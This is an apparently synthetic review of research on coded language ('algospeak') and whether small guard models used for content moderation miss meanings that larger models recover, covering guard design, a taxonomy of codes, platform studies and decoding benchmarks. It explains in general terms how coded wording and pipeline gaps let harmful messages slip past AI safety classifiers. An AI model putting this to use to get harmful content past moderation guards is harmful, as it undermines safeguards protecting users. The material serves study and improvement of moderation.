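# Coded Language and Small Moderation Models: Do Guards Miss What Larger Models Understand?

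## Guards, generators and the kinds of coded language

Content moderation means deciding which messages may stay on a platform or reach a user. People do part of this work and software does the rest. Much of that software now consists of language models, called guards, that are used only to label text as safe or unsafe. The larger language model that answers users, and that a guard often protects, is called the generator.

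Coded language is wording that hides a meaning the intended reader can still recover. People use it for many reasons, from embarrassment to crime. Coded language used on a platform to avoid automated moderation, real or supposed, is usually called algospeak. If the intended reader understands the code and the guard does not, the guard can label a harmful message "safe" and let it through. This difference in understanding is the comprehension gap. How often it lets harm through, and whether poor understanding is the cause, are empirical questions that are easy to confuse without knowing what a guard does.

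### Where a guard sits and what it returns

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It can label the user's request before the generator answers and the reply before the user sees it. A guard can also run while the generator is still writing. In the set-up described in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the software may hold back a little of the reply to give the guard time to check it.

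A social platform may have no generator. The guard screens posts that people write for other people, so the human audience's understanding is what matters. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* describes mental-health algospeak that got past moderation on TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram. On Tellmi, a platform for talking about mental health, human moderators had let one such term through, and the content was harmless.

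How hard coded language is for a guard depends on where the guard sits. A guard that screens prompts before they reach the generator sees only the user's coded message. A guard placed after the generator reads the reply, which is easier to classify if the generator understood the code and answered in plain words, as it may well do. A guard that moderates posts on a platform has no such reply to read and must classify the coded post itself.

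HiveTraceGuard-Pro computes a score for "safe" and a score for "unsafe" and returns the word with the higher score, so it flags a text when the probability of "unsafe" exceeds one half. Other guards return more than a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that takes a written policy along with the text and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. In both cases, the surrounding application decides whether to block, refuse or rewrite.

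### Why guards are usually small

A guard runs on every message, often twice. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard that Uber places around its customer-facing assistants. Users have to wait while it checks their message and again while it checks the reply, so the engineers set a target of under 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten and limited the guard's answer to a single token (a word or piece of a word), either allow or block. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that benchmarks ignore the cost of the tokens a guard uses for reasoning, although every one adds to the expense of running a deployed system.

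Guards therefore drop written-out reasoning first. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guards with and without it on the same data and found that it did not improve accuracy. Na adds that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. Coded text is an obvious candidate for a harder benchmark.

Whether Uber's chosen model counts as small depends on how size is measured, because it has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. The smaller models that Uber tried show that a small guard can err by blocking too much as well as by missing harm. A 3-billion-parameter model wrongly approved 11% of a general set of attacks, compared with 15% for the chosen model, but it approved only 49–67% of harmless requests, compared with 99–100% for the chosen model.

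Some operators use small and large models together. OpenAI finds its large reasoning guard too slow and costly to run on all platform content, so smaller, faster classifiers select what it reviews. If they don't select a coded message, it never reaches the larger model that might have understood it.

### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 messages, 50 harmful and 950 harmless. It labels 10 of the harmful messages safe and 19 of the harmless ones unsafe. Its miss rate, the share of harmful messages labeled safe, is 10/50, or 20%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages labeled unsafe, is 19/950, or 2%.

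Both rates are necessary, and each has its own denominator. This guard labels 97.1% of all messages correctly, but a guard that labeled every message "safe" would score 95%. Averages can also hide failures on coded language. If 5 of the 50 harmful messages are coded and the guard passes all five, its miss rate on coded text is 100%, while its overall miss rate is still 20%.

### Reading, recovering, judging

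Labeling a coded text takes three steps: reading its visible form, recovering its meaning and judging that meaning. The verb "unalive" is a mild example. Merriam-Webster's entry *unalive* defines it as a euphemism for "kill" or "die" that arose on video platforms, where people wanted to keep their videos and comments from being removed.

The word itself is easy to read because it combines a common prefix with a common adjective, and none of its letters are swapped or masked.

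The parts of "unalive" suggest "not living", but they do not reveal that the word has become a verb for killing, often for killing oneself. Old books would mislead a model because they use "unalive" as an adjective meaning unmoved or unaffected, a sense that Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024) traces back to 1812. The earliest use of the verb it reports is from 2013, in an animated Spider-Man series whose character Deadpool cannot bring himself to say "kill". The verb appeared on TikTok in early 2021, and the American Dialect Society made it Euphemism of the Year for 2021. A model must either have learned this recent meaning from its training text or infer it from the sentence it is given.

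The last step is to judge the message, and a guard can get this wrong even when it understands the coded word. Dictionary.com's entry for *unalive* illustrates the verb with a game in which the player must unalive all enemies and with people on social media who talk about unaliving themselves. The verb means much the same in both, but only in the second might someone need help. According to Grammarphobia, schoolchildren have handed in essays on Hamlet unaliving himself. A guard that flagged every use of the word would often be wrong, even though it recovered the meaning each time.

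A guard may pass a harmful message because it didn't recover the meaning (a comprehension failure) or because it recovered the harmful meaning and still returned "safe" (a judgment failure). Both produce the same wrong label, so the label alone doesn't show which failure occurred. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls these capability and policy failures and argues that they need opposite remedies. More training on verdicts can repair bad judgment, but it won't help a guard that can't recover the meaning.

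### Eleven classes of code

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) give the fullest current classification of coded language. They sort codes by how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it, and deliberately leave out motive and topic. They alternated between existing theory and samples of real posts four times, until they needed no new class for a fresh sample. The final classification has 11 classes and 33 finer sub-mechanisms. Two annotators then applied it to 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and agreed well on the classes (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.79).

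The table groups the classes by what a reader needs to recover the meaning. Firoozfar and colleagues do not group them this way. The last column gives the number of posts in which the annotators found each class. These counts don't show how common each class is outside the sample, because the researchers deliberately oversampled posts with suspected code.

| Recovery needs | Class | How the reader gets back to the meaning | Posts |
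|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Orthographic transformation | Sees through swapped, masked or separated characters | 151 |
| Likeness | Phonetic substitution | Sounds the text out | 331 |
| Likeness | Morpho-lexical encoding | Recognises familiar parts inside a new word | 56 |
| A reversible rule | Formal encoding systems | Applies a fixed procedure backwards | 63 |
| Social knowledge | Formal compression | Knows what initials or a clipped word stand for | 240 |
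| Social knowledge | Conventional sign reassignment | Knows the second meaning of an ordinary word or number | 128 |
| Social knowledge | Referential alias encoding | Knows whom or what a nickname denotes | 29 |
| Social knowledge | Semantic circumlocution | Infers the topic from a euphemism or a vague description | 135 |
| Social knowledge | Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | Follows a resemblance or an association | 45 |
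| A mixture | Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Takes an emoji as a picture, a sound, a letter or an instruction | 72 |
| A mixture | Cross-linguistic transformation | Knows the other language or script | 10 |

Three plainer terms cover most experiments in this field. A surface disguise changes a word's spelling or characters but leaves it recognisable, so it falls under orthographic transformation. A cipher is a formal encoding system. A code word is an ordinary or invented word with a hidden meaning, and it usually falls under conventional sign reassignment.

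The categories overlap, and 257 (14.8%) of the 1,737 coded expressions that the annotators marked combined two or more mechanisms. "Unalive" would count as both a euphemism and a new word made from familiar parts. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that marginalised people use the same mechanisms to talk about sensitive subjects as harmful users do to evade moderation. The taxonomy, which also helped large models detect coded language, therefore bears on what a message means but doesn't settle whether it is harmful.

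### What the codes demand of a small model

Likeness depends on letters and sounds, but language models receive tokens and do not take in letters directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a leading space, a capital or a neighbouring symbol can change how a word splits into tokens, so a model has to learn the same word's spelling many times. A token also does not fully supply its spelling to the model. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) finds that the model does much of the work of reconstructing the letters in its later layers.

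Larger models seem to do better here, but size alone doesn't explain the results. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked models to count letters in words and find their positions. GPT-4o answered 71% correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 50%, yet Mistral-7B came within about five points of a Llama model ten times its size. Surface disguises also suit small guards because a program can produce thousands of altered spellings for training. Oblakov and colleagues did this with eight kinds of alteration.

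To understand a cipher, a model has to identify the rule, apply it to the whole string and interpret the result. A generator can write out the decoded text as it goes and read it back. A guard that answers with a single token has to do everything in one pass, so the difficulty comes as much from the format of its answer as from its size.

For social knowledge there is nothing to compute. Either training has left the association in the model or the context has to supply it, and here the evidence on size is strongest. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list real scholarly references on 24 topics, from very broad to very obscure, and checked the answers. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the quality of recall with

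$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training text), σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation, and for 74–94% within single model families. Since the two logarithms add, a smaller model needs a more common topic to reach the same quality. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. A fresh code word is rare almost by definition. Still, scholarly references are not slang, and a sentence often gives away what an unfamiliar word means.

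OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) offers a closer comparison because it tests one guard in two sizes. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall with short questions, the larger version answered 14.2% correctly and the smaller 7.2%. When they had to label texts correctly under several policies at once, the larger scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. If other guards show the same pattern, shrinking one should hurt its ability to recover socially shared meanings well before it hurts its judgment in applying a policy.

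### What a clean test requires

A high miss rate on coded text does not by itself establish a comprehension gap. Four conditions have to hold.

A guard's failure to catch a disguised message can be attributed to the disguise only if the guard catches the plain version. Guards differ considerably even on plain text. Zhang and colleagues tested two well-known guards on plain text and found that the shares of harmless material they blocked differed by 22 percentage points.

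A generator or the human audience must also be able to read the coded version. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off for the writer, in which heavier alteration makes detection harder but means fewer readers understand the text. It defines a point beyond which the majority of the audience can no longer follow most of the conversation. A generator that cannot decode a request will often give a harmless reply, so the test has to distinguish a failure to understand from safe behaviour. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) labels comprehension failures separately from safe responses and harmful compliance, and has a fourth label for replies too garbled to classify.

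Then the guard must pass the coded version of that same message. Matching message by message matters because the total passed in code can overstate the gap. Suppose a guard passes 85 of 100 harmful messages written in code. It would have passed 20 of those 85 even in plain words, and another 20 are too scrambled for anyone to read. That leaves 45 messages that the guard would catch in plain words but passes in code, even though a reader can understand the coded version. Only those 45 are evidence of a gap, and even they could be judgment failures.

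Finally, harmless text has to go through the same disguise, because a guard that flagged everything odd-looking would have a miss rate of zero on coded text without understanding any of it. Oblakov and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 1.6% on clean requests and 26.2% on the same kind of text in a keyboard-layout disguise.

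## What studies of platforms show about users who write in code

People tend to treat three claims about algospeak as one: that users alter words, that they do it to avoid filters, and that the filters then miss the altered words. Each claim needs its own evidence. Counting altered words in a large collection of posts is enough to show the first. To find out why users alter words, researchers have to ask them or infer a motive from the pattern. To show that filters miss the altered words, researchers would need to know what the platform did with the coded post and what it would have done with the same post in plain words, and platforms don't publish that.

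### What creators say about their reasons

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) draws on interviews with TikTok creators from June and July 2022, when research on algospeak had barely begun. The team collected 70 coded terms from news articles and social media posts, including masked spellings, emojis and invented words. Many of the terms related to sex, race, sexuality or death. The researchers searched TikTok for videos that used the terms and wrote to 198 of the creators, 19 of whom agreed to an interview. The interviewees were 19 to 32 years old, mostly white, mostly women and mostly American, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

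These creators wrote in code because they thought that TikTok's software looked for unwanted words regardless of context, restricted videos at random, left worse ones up and treated Black, disabled and LGBTQ+ creators more harshly. One creator of educational videos about sexual assault had a video removed for "harassment" after writing that word out, and said that such videos stayed up when the word was partly masked. Another posted a video on LGBTQ+ issues eleven times before it reached TikTok's main feed, and by then it contained a lot of coded language.

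All 19 interviewees had already used algospeak, so the interviews can't show how common it is. They also can't show that it is mostly harmless, because the researchers left out videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism to protect themselves and potential interviewees. The interviews do show that people use code for speech of obvious value, such as advice on contraception.

"Unalive" has a similar history. Adam Aleksic, who has written a book about algospeak, told the Illinois broadcaster WILL that a mental-health community on TikTok adopted the word because its members needed a way to tell their stories and share resources. News organisations write in code too. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle writes that TikTok flagged some videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team now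 masks words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids euphemisms because people outside a particular language or group may not understand them.

In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), the linguist Kendra Calhoun says that users of every background censor their own language on TikTok. Those who most feared suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Calhoun adds that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation to check this fear against.

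### How often people alter words

In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) measured how often creators use coded language, which interviews can't show, in 200,913 Chinese movie-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels. In these videos, a narrator retells the plot of a film and on-screen captions repeat the narration. At least 73 of the channels also run on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, usually with many more followers there, so Zhao assumes that the creators had Chinese platforms in mind when they wrote their captions.

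Software read the captions off the screen. A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on examples, then proposed altered words and their likely originals. Zhao checked every proposal by hand, which produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. It covers only alterations that replace Chinese characters with Latin letters spelling or abbreviating their sound. Zhao left out split words, omissions, emojis and substitute expressions because they are harder to detect reliably, so the counts are a minimum.

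About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Even words in the dictionary were altered only 2.7% of the time, based on Zhao's counts by subject, which add up to about 90,000 altered occurrences and 3.2 million unaltered ones. The practice is concentrated in a minority of channels, with 30% of channels altering more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

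| Subject of the word | Altered occurrences | Share of occurrences altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.65% |
| "Most", "first" and other absolute terms | 10,082 | 1.79% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 1.18% |

Killing is common in film plots, which explains why words about it come up so often but not why creators altered them at twice the overall rate. Sexual words, which feature regularly in English-language accounts of algospeak, make up under 2% of the alterations because film summaries contain few of them. Creators altered them at about the average rate.

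The dictionary has very few coded words for forbidden political subjects, including variants of Chinese leaders' names and of words for LGBTQ topics. Zhao attributes this to creators avoiding these subjects altogether because they expect severe censorship and account penalties. If so, a count of coded words misses the subjects on which users feel most constrained.

The creators also left the soundtrack uncoded, so the narrator says aloud the word that the caption masks. A platform that transcribes speech would still receive it. Either the creators believe that only written text is at risk, or they are following a habit they haven't thought through. The TikTok interviews support the first explanation, since those creators mostly used code in writing and felt they could often get away with saying the word.

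### Real rules and supposed ones

To study why creators altered words, Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, two commercial services that creators consult before posting to find words a platform might object to. Zhao restored the altered captions to plain text, drew a random 5% sample and had both services flag risky terms. Of the 171 words in the sample that creators had altered, at least one service flagged 61, or 36%. Cizhua also raised 947 flags, and Check51 raised 3,116, on words that creators had left unaltered.

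The other 64% reflects disagreement between the creators' guesses about platform rules and the services' guesses. It is not a miss rate on coded language, because the services checked plain text. The services also differ from each other. Cizhua's most common reason for a flag was uncivil or violent language (21%), while Check51's was China's advertising law or earlier penalty cases (33%).

The advertising law is useful here because it is a real, public rule, which forbids absolute claims such as "the best" in advertisements. Zhao compared 498 videos in which the narrator breaks off to promote a product with other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. Creators altered absolute terms more often in the videos with advertisements (3.0% against 2.2%), but they less often altered words about police (1.3% against 3.3%) and words about poison and drugs (2.6% against 5.4%). Across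 all words, the alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in videos with advertisements, although Zhao had predicted it would be higher.

The extra care with absolute terms makes sense if creators know the rule and follow it where it applies. Zhao has no explanation for the drop in the rest. But creators also altered absolute terms in ordinary videos, where the law shouldn't matter. A Douyin vice-president, Liang Li, has said informally that the restrictions cover only e-commerce and that many lists of forbidden words are rumours. Douyin has an interest in saying so, and users have some reason to doubt it. The China Media Project (2022) reports that Douyin sent Li Shanglong, a popular author, eight violation notices in one day over word choices, and that each notice interrupted a live stream.

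TikTok's users have even less information, because the platform publishes no list of banned words (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024, *Among the New Words*). Creators therefore avoid related words too, as a precaution. One of the 19 creators interviewed talked openly about abortion and was surprised that others thought they needed a code for it.

Some of the supposed filtering is real, though. When Klug and colleagues searched TikTok for their 70 terms, three returned no videos and instead brought up a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline. All three used words that sounded like the sensitive one. TikTok had evidently connected the sound with the meaning, at least for search, but it may use a different system to filter uploaded videos.

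*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. Of these, 12.8% reported that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% that it had suppressed something, meaning that it left the post up but showed it to fewer people. Users can see when a post has been removed but mostly have to guess whether one has been suppressed. The questionnaire gave very few views as a possible sign of suppression, but a video can also get very few views because few people like it.

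Respondents' beliefs about censorship did not closely match their experience. Nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that TikTok's software censors posts about social justice, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they posted such content or reported losing it. Users also learn from each other what to fear. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) calls the belief in hidden suppression a folk theory, an informal explanation users build from what they see. It cites an earlier survey in which 44% of users concluded that they were being suppressed because their views, likes or comments had dropped, and it aims to show where such comparisons fail.

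Zhao concludes that algospeak depends more on what users believe about moderation than on what platforms moderate. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn about guards from how often users write in algospeak, because many of the coded words on a platform could be ones its guard would have passed in plain spelling.

### Code that carries harm

Daniel Klug, a co-author of the interview study, says in iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak’s grocery store* that people who raise awareness and people who spread hate use the same coded terms. Studies of people who spread hate rely on reading their posts, since extremists seldom volunteer for interviews.

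*Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (Gentile and Gomez O’Keefe, 2025), a study for the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, examines comments under a single TikTok video. The Daily Mail posted the video, which was about Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and it drew 131,000 comments within days. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into praise for Musk, comments in other languages, us-against-them comments and coded far-right language. People who wrote in code used numbers, emojis with a second meaning and historical allusions, in some cases to belittle the Holocaust or hint at violence.

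Some commenters publicly explained to others how to use the codes properly, which suggests that secrecy was not the codes' only purpose. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe stress that the codes also mark who belongs to the group. They present the codes as a way around moderation as well, but the same comment section contained openly Nazi slogans, and some accounts displayed swastikas or pictures of Hitler. When openly Nazi content stays up too, the survival of coded comments is not evidence that the codes helped them avoid moderation.

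Extremists may also use code for legal reasons. According to Worldcrunch, two researchers who tracked far-right codes on German-language TikTok found more than 1,800 accounts in three days. Such codes let people convey messages that might be criminal in plain words without risking prosecution. Someone worried about prosecution would use code even on a platform with no filter.

People also spread codes they don't understand. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes an antisemitic meme that passed for a harmless joke on TikTok. Some users joined in without knowing what it meant, then deleted their videos and apologised.

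In the largest search for harmful coded language, *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) examined 721,236 Reddit discussions about climate for "toxic algospeak", which they define as coded language that conveys harm while evading detection. They kept the 13,780 posts with an evasion score of 0.60 or more, which is 1.9% of the total, though that share depends on the threshold. A high score means that a post was judged evasive, which does not establish that Reddit's moderators or software tried to catch it and failed.

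Agarwal and Falade used a language model to assess the harm, and its assessments agreed substantially with a consensus of experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66, against 0.991 on a baseline of hate speech. At 0.66, one set accounts for about 44% of the variation in the other, so the model looks much less dependable on this material than on the baseline. The method is also circular, because a language model can count only the harm it detects. A study that relies on one will therefore tend to understate the harm from codes that such models miss. Zhao's dictionary has the same weakness, because GPT-4o proposed the entries.

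In their Reddit study, Agarwal and Falade find that general readers can detect a euphemism if they notice that it is one, but that misused scientific jargon takes an expert to detect. A coded text may therefore have no single human audience whose understanding a guard could match.

### Whether the code keeps posts online

*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) comes closest to a test. In August 2024, its researchers collected TikTok posts that played the wordless opening of a song whose lyrics call for killing people of Turkish descent. In 65 coded posts, ambiguous images conveyed the rest of the message. Another 38 posts had explicit hate in the caption or on-screen text. In early December, 75% of the coded posts were still online, compared with 53% of the explicit ones.

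That is the direction one would expect if code helps, but the groups are so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a few percentage points to about 40. The researchers also couldn't tell whether TikTok had removed a missing post or its author had deleted it. Some posts disappeared because the user's whole account was gone, possibly because of something explicit the user had posted elsewhere.

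A second song complicates this result. Its lyrics are openly murderous and the posts play them aloud, yet 86% of these posts were still online in December, a higher share than for the coded ones. Among the posts that also had hateful text, the share was 59%. Hateful text seems to predict a post's disappearance far better than hateful lyrics do. So a post may stay up because its harmful words are in the soundtrack, even if nobody has disguised them.

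The interviewed TikTok creators were fairly confident that code works. They reported fewer problems after adopting it, and one estimated its success rate at 90%. But twelve of the 19 thought TikTok was gradually learning the codes, and several found that new words held up better than altered spellings. These are impressions, and a video that did well with coded language might have done just as well without it.

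Missing posts can make code look more effective than it is. If users post 100 coded messages and the platform removes 90, a researcher who arrives a month later finds only the ten that got past moderation, and might conclude that the code never fails. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) partly addresses this with a dataset of German political TikToks that tracks deletions. The study examined deleted posts from around the 2024 state election in Saxony in the hope of finding more intolerant content among them. However, the fact that a post was deleted does not show who took it down.

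The opposite error is to credit a code with protecting a post that would have stayed up without it. That error could be large. In Zhao's captions, creators altered words 90,000 times, but the same words appeared in plain Chinese 3.2 million times, in videos that were still on YouTube when Zhao collected them.

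## Tests of whether language models can decode coded terms

Outsiders can't inspect a platform's filter, but they can ask a language model what a coded term means and grade its answer. A decoding test requires the model to supply the hidden meaning, while a detection test only requires it to notice that a post contains coded language. The model doesn't have to decide in either test whether the post should stay up.

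### Famous terms with generous hints

In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) gave GPT-4 the list of algospeak that Klug's team had compiled for interviews with TikTok creators. GPT-4 correctly decoded 54 of the 68 terms, or 79.4%. It decoded all 17 words whose altered spelling produced an unfamiliar string and all five abbreviations, but only 60% of the emoji codes. Fillies and Paschke then added an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed. GPT-4 got 13 of those right, bringing the total to 67 terms, or 98.5%.

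The test conditions favoured GPT-4. Each prompt told it what kind of change to expect, such as a likeness in sound, and the researchers had adjusted the prompts on these same terms until it got more than half of each class right. They retested only the terms it had missed, so the second try could not lower its score. The terms had also been in the news since 2022, and Fillies and Paschke suspect that GPT-4 learned some of them from that coverage.

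### Slang from two extremist forums

For *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) chose slang that fewer outsiders know. They collected 19.4 million posts made up to November 2024 on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. They used a statistical method to select 3,050 words that looked typical of each forum. Sociologists who specialise in these groups then accepted a word as in-group language if seeing it elsewhere would make them suspect the writer belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

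Researchers tested how well seven models, with roughly 7 to 72 billion parameters, could classify words as in-group language or not. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that really are in-group) and recall (the share of in-group words that the model flags). Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did best on both forums, scoring 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because nearly half of the Incels candidates were in-group words. A model that labeled every word in-group would score 63% on Incels but only 23% on Stormfront. Llama beat that baseline by about 17 points on Incels and 41 points on Stormfront.

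The Incels score also depends heavily on how the forum builds words. Of the accepted words, 570 contain one of seven recurring parts, and without those words the best score falls to 71.0%. The recurring parts made a word easier to recognise but no easier to define. Llama, for example, sometimes interpreted one common suffix as related to excelling. In a second task, the models had to pick the in-group words out of a whole post, and the results were much the same.

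The researchers tested only Llama 3.3 on the third task, defining terms, and experts checked 2,400 of its answers. When the prompt gave an Incels word and said only that some online group used it as in-group language, Llama defined 44.7% of the words correctly. When the prompt also named the forum and its ideology and included ten posts containing the word, the figure rose to 90.3%. A few of the failures without this context were refusals to discuss a hateful term, so they don't show whether Llama could define it.

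On Stormfront, Llama reached 73.5% with ten posts. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront uses more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is seldom clear from a sentence.

A guard often receives one message, so the results with a single example post are closer to how it is used. One post helped a lot on Stormfront but only a little on Incels, and sometimes it misled the model. Even ten posts didn't help with a transphobic term that is also the name of a helicopter, because all ten were about helicopters. Some errors would matter a great deal to a moderator, such as when Llama, reading one post, took a term for suicide to mean forming romantic relationships and a reference to mass murder to mean emotional distress.

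The study builds on earlier work on dog whistles, ordinary-looking expressions that carry a second meaning for insiders. In 2023, Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues asked a model for the covert meanings of 300 dog whistles. Its answers improved when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. They tested recognition in real posts on only five examples, a limitation that de Kock and colleagues set out to address.

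### Noticing a code without reading it

Firoozfar and colleagues asked three large models whether each of 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, which the team had annotated, contained coded language. Adding the team's own taxonomy of coding mechanisms to the prompt raised accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3% for GPT-5.4, from 82.2% to 83.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 79.8% to 82.8% for DeepSeek V4. Simple classifiers trained on word and letter patterns reached about 68% on posts whose keywords had not appeared in their training data. Labeling every post as uncoded would have scored 55%.

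Firoozfar and colleagues tried four older taxonomies, and two of them made GPT-5.4 perform slightly worse than it did with no taxonomy. They attribute this to incomplete coverage, because a taxonomy that omits some mechanisms gives the model poor guidance on posts that use them.

The reported accuracy and average recall imply that GPT-5.4 caught about 60% of coded posts without the taxonomy and 77% with it. The share of uncoded posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 7% to 10%. The taxonomy therefore made the model more likely to flag any post and better at distinguishing coded posts from uncoded ones.

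With the taxonomy in its prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 95% of posts containing a cipher and 94% of those with altered characters, but only 71% of posts in which an ordinary word or number had a second meaning. Without the taxonomy, it caught 59% of the cipher posts. Ciphers seem easy to spot once the prompt describes them because, unlike code words, they look unusual. However, the classes come from the team's own taxonomy, so this breakdown favours the prompt that contains it.

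Spotting a cipher doesn't require decoding it. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) annotated 7,744 Chinese Google Maps reviews of restaurants and other businesses and found coded language in 900. Some customers had hidden complaints in text that looks friendly or nonsensical to outsiders. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to name the coding mechanism, it did best on ciphers, with an F1 of 0.74, although the annotators had left those reviews undecoded because they couldn't interpret them directly.

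Firoozfar and colleagues tested their English-language prompts on 800 of the Chinese reviews, about half of them coded. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3% and DeepSeek V4 54.9%, little better than guessing, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.9%. Their taxonomy raised the scores to 70.0%, 62.9% and 80.7%, respectively.

Part of the difficulty may be how coded language is defined. Firoozfar and colleagues look for hidden sensitive meanings, but the most frequent coded item in the reviews, with 102 occurrences, is a playful respelling of the Chinese word for "of". A model could understand the respelling and still find no hidden meaning in it.

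### What a larger model adds

Wan and colleagues also ran smaller models on the reviews. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.78 at detecting coded reviews, compared with 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen found only 43% of the coded reviews. Llama found 68%, but about two-thirds of the reviews it flagged contained no code.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring comprehension, because it gives models the same reviews in code and in plain words. The models predicted how many stars each customer gave. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

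| Model | Code translated into plain words | Code left in | Code blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.27 | 1.90 | 1.60 |

Translating the coded terms made almost no difference to DeepSeek's and Gemini's results. DeepSeek did much worse when the terms were blanked out, so it must have been using information from them. Both small models made far larger errors on the coded text than on the translation, and they did better with the terms blanked out than with them left in. The small models seem to have taken the terms literally and been misled.

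That is good evidence of a comprehension gap on harmless text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The small models are also older, and the five models differ in how much Chinese they learned. Translation is an imperfect control too, because the researchers used a dictionary to replace each code, and some codes change meaning with context.

Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, compared GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B, the two sizes of the model from which OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard guards. The researchers picked 100 messages from Discord chats related to cybercrime, choosing ones that looked hard to interpret. Three graduate students used the full channel history, web searches and a language model to write a reference interpretation of each message, which a security expert reviewed. Three other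 students then compared the models' interpretations with the references.

Given only the message, the smaller model matched the reference on 33 of 100 messages and the larger on 37. Given the 20 messages before and 20 after as well, the smaller matched 41 and the larger 58. That lead of 17 is a rough estimate, because each model produced only one reading per message in each condition and the raters agreed only moderately. With a sample of 100 messages, the true lead could plausibly be as small as three.

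The larger gpt-oss-safeguard's advantage appeared mainly when it had a conversation as context. This is a little surprising, because the smaller model answers only half as many factual questions correctly, and stored knowledge matters most on isolated messages. A guard that receives one message at a time would lose most of the larger model's advantage, and one that screens messages as people send them has no access to the 20 that follow.

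The students who wrote the references did far worse than the models at first. On average they matched 2.7 messages from the text alone, 5.3 with the surrounding conversation and 62.7 with all their resources. But they were outsiders to these chats, so the comparison doesn't show that the models understood more than the intended readers did.

De Kock and colleagues likewise report that larger models tended to recognise in-group words better than smaller ones. They asked only their 70-billion-parameter Llama for definitions, so their study can't show how much decoding ability a smaller model loses.

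### New slang and filtered training text

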